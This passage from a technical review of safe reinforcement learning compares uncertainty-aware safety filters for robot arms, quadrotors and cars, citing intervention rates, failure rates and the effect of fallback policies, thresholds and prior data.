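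*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) comes closest to a matched comparison of different uncertainty measures. Its filter, UNISafe, uses a learned model of a robot arm's camera images to predict the results of the arm's actions. It treats a predicted result as a failure if the model labels it as one or if the predictions of an ensemble differ too much. It measures this disagreement as the entropy of the ensemble's pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions, which separates uncertainty due to missing data from noise. The robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

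| Filter | Steps overridden | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 7.2% | 30% | 68% |
| Known failures and predicted noise | 38.7% | 25% | 64% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 37.7% | 20% | 72% |
| Known failures and a measure that mixes the two | 50.9% | 18% | 54% |
| Conservative training without an uncertainty estimate | 54.8% | 41% | 47% |

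UNISafe and the noise-based filter intervened almost equally often, but UNISafe had fewer failures and more successes. The mixed measure had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it intervened so much that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. Conservative training is the clearest example of caution that didn't help, since it overrode more than half the steps and had as many failures as using no filter.

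In a test with a real robot and a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. They gave the filter without uncertainty a stricter safety threshold than UNISafe, to make the comparison fairer. That filter still failed in 82 percent of the tests, compared with 8 percent for UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened more than twice as often, so the stricter threshold didn't make the other filter as cautious as UNISafe.

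Where the uncertainty doesn't follow the errors, it can cause needless interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* gives an example with a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground, in which one variant's shield relied on a physics model that no longer matched the terrain. The predicted safety fell to about 0.5 while the value for the state the robot reached stayed near 1. The ensemble's disagreement rose at the same moments, and the shield corrected actions that needed no correction.

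The same method takes a pessimistic average over its critics, but it also allows larger violations of its safety condition when they disagree, which weakens the correction where uncertainty is higher. The paper's only ablation changes the length of the look-ahead, so it doesn't show whether either use of uncertainty helped.

The earlier results for the Uncertain Safety Critic without refinement and for Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic also suggest that an uncertainty estimate can be worse than a simple bias if the estimate is inaccurate or the method uses it badly.

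### A fallback that is safer than the blocked action

Blocking an action helps only if the agent then does something safer. In the example with 1,000 actions, the gate with a margin uses the fallback 200 times. If unfamiliar actions fail 15 percent of the time and the fallback fails 10 percent of the time, the fallback adds 20 failures, for a total of 44. That is still fewer than the 54 with no gate. If the fallback fails 20 percent of the time, the total is 64, and the robot would have been safer without the gate.

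Seo and colleagues found that a filter that ignored uncertainty raised the failure rate of a task policy learned by imitation from 44 to 51 percent. UNISafe, which also trains its fallback to avoid uncertain predictions, lowered the rate to 15 percent, but 28 percent of its runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 4 percent without a filter. None of the experiments here removes only the fallback, so they don't isolate its effect.

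The fallback can also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues therefore add a rule that stops the robot and asks for human help if the ensemble disagrees too much about the fallback action. In their demonstrations, changing the colour of the target block didn't stop the robot, but much larger visual changes did. Stopping works for an arm holding a block but wouldn't help a quadrotor in flight. Kahn and colleagues avoid needing a separate recovery policy by having the robot slow down, which works only where slower is safer.

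### Informative data at a tolerable cost

A margin for uncertainty is most useful if it is temporary, so the agent needs data that reduce its uncertainty. Slow collisions provide such data with less damage. A collision at 0.4 metres per second has a sixteenth of the energy of one at 1.6, but it still gives the network an example of what an obstacle looks like. The pilot of the real quadrotor reduced the damage further by taking over just before a crash, and the algorithm recorded the takeover as a collision.

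RACER's adaptive limit follows the same idea. Removing it raised failures by more than half in both driving tasks, without a clear change in final speed. However, the agent may learn little from slow driving about dangers that appear only at high speed, such as rolling over in a sharp turn. It then has to approach those speeds gradually, and even with RACER, the car rolled over many times in simulation.

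An agent without enough data it can practically collect can stay cautious permanently. Kahn and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for their quadrotor's lower final speed. It may have settled into a poor strategy because it didn't actively look for better ones, or its uncertainty may have been too high. More accurate uncertainty estimates would help with the second problem, but the first needs deliberate exploration.

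### A tolerance that the agent can reach

An uncertainty margin also has to leave the agent some useful actions at the start. The flat prior and strict tolerance in the BridgeCross grid ruled out every untried action beside the danger, and lowering the tolerance further wouldn't have helped.

The threshold on the uncertainty itself also matters. Seo and colleagues varied it in a simulated car task where the training data contained no failures. With the threshold they calibrated on held-out runs, the filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. With a stricter threshold, it correctly classified 85 percent of safe states. With a looser one, it correctly classified 98 percent of safe states but only 43 percent of unsafe ones. Setting the threshold a little too strict was much less harmful than setting it a little too loose in this task, though a robot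 that has to learn everything from its own exploration could lose more from a threshold that is too strict.

Unfamiliar states aren't always dangerous. In Seo and colleagues' car task with an obstacle in the middle, the area outside the map was safe but absent from the data. They used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, because otherwise the filter would have penalised the car for driving away from the obstacle. A designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar regions are safe can't make this correction.

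### Some knowledge at the start, but not too much data

Yang (2023) states, in the propositions accompanying the doctoral thesis *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent can't ensure safety during training without prior knowledge. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which leads to a fatal drop, and has no information about which. Whatever rule it uses, its chance of dying is at least one-half in one of the two possible arrangements of the doors. An agent with a perfectly accurate belief would know that both doors are risky, but that wouldn't help it choose.

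All the successful methods here started with some information. The real quadrotor had its six piloted flights, SEVI's designers used 50 failed runs to set its thresholds, and RACER needs a range of cautious actions known to be fairly safe. Seo and colleagues found that recorded failures aren't always necessary. In their experiment with a car and an obstacle, they started with 1,000 expert runs that never entered a state where a collision was unavoidable, then added different numbers of random runs, some of which ended in collisions. The table shows how well the resulting filters distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

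| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy without uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy with uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no examples of failure, the uncertainty-aware filter could still treat the gap in the expert data as dangerous, while the ordinary filter had nothing to learn from. Ten random runs were enough to bring it to 0.93. With 500 runs, the ordinary filter had seen enough collisions to do equally well, so the uncertainty made no difference.

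Success-only data worked less well on the harder block task. A filter trained on 1,500 successful runs, which treated everything unfamiliar as a possible failure, reduced the failure rate from 41 to 28 percent. UNISafe reached 20 percent with 3,000 runs that included failures. A designer who can safely collect many varied failures, for instance in an accurate simulator, may therefore gain more from that data than from a better uncertainty estimate. The estimate helps most when such failures are impractical to collect but the agent has enough safe experience to recognise what is unfamiliar.
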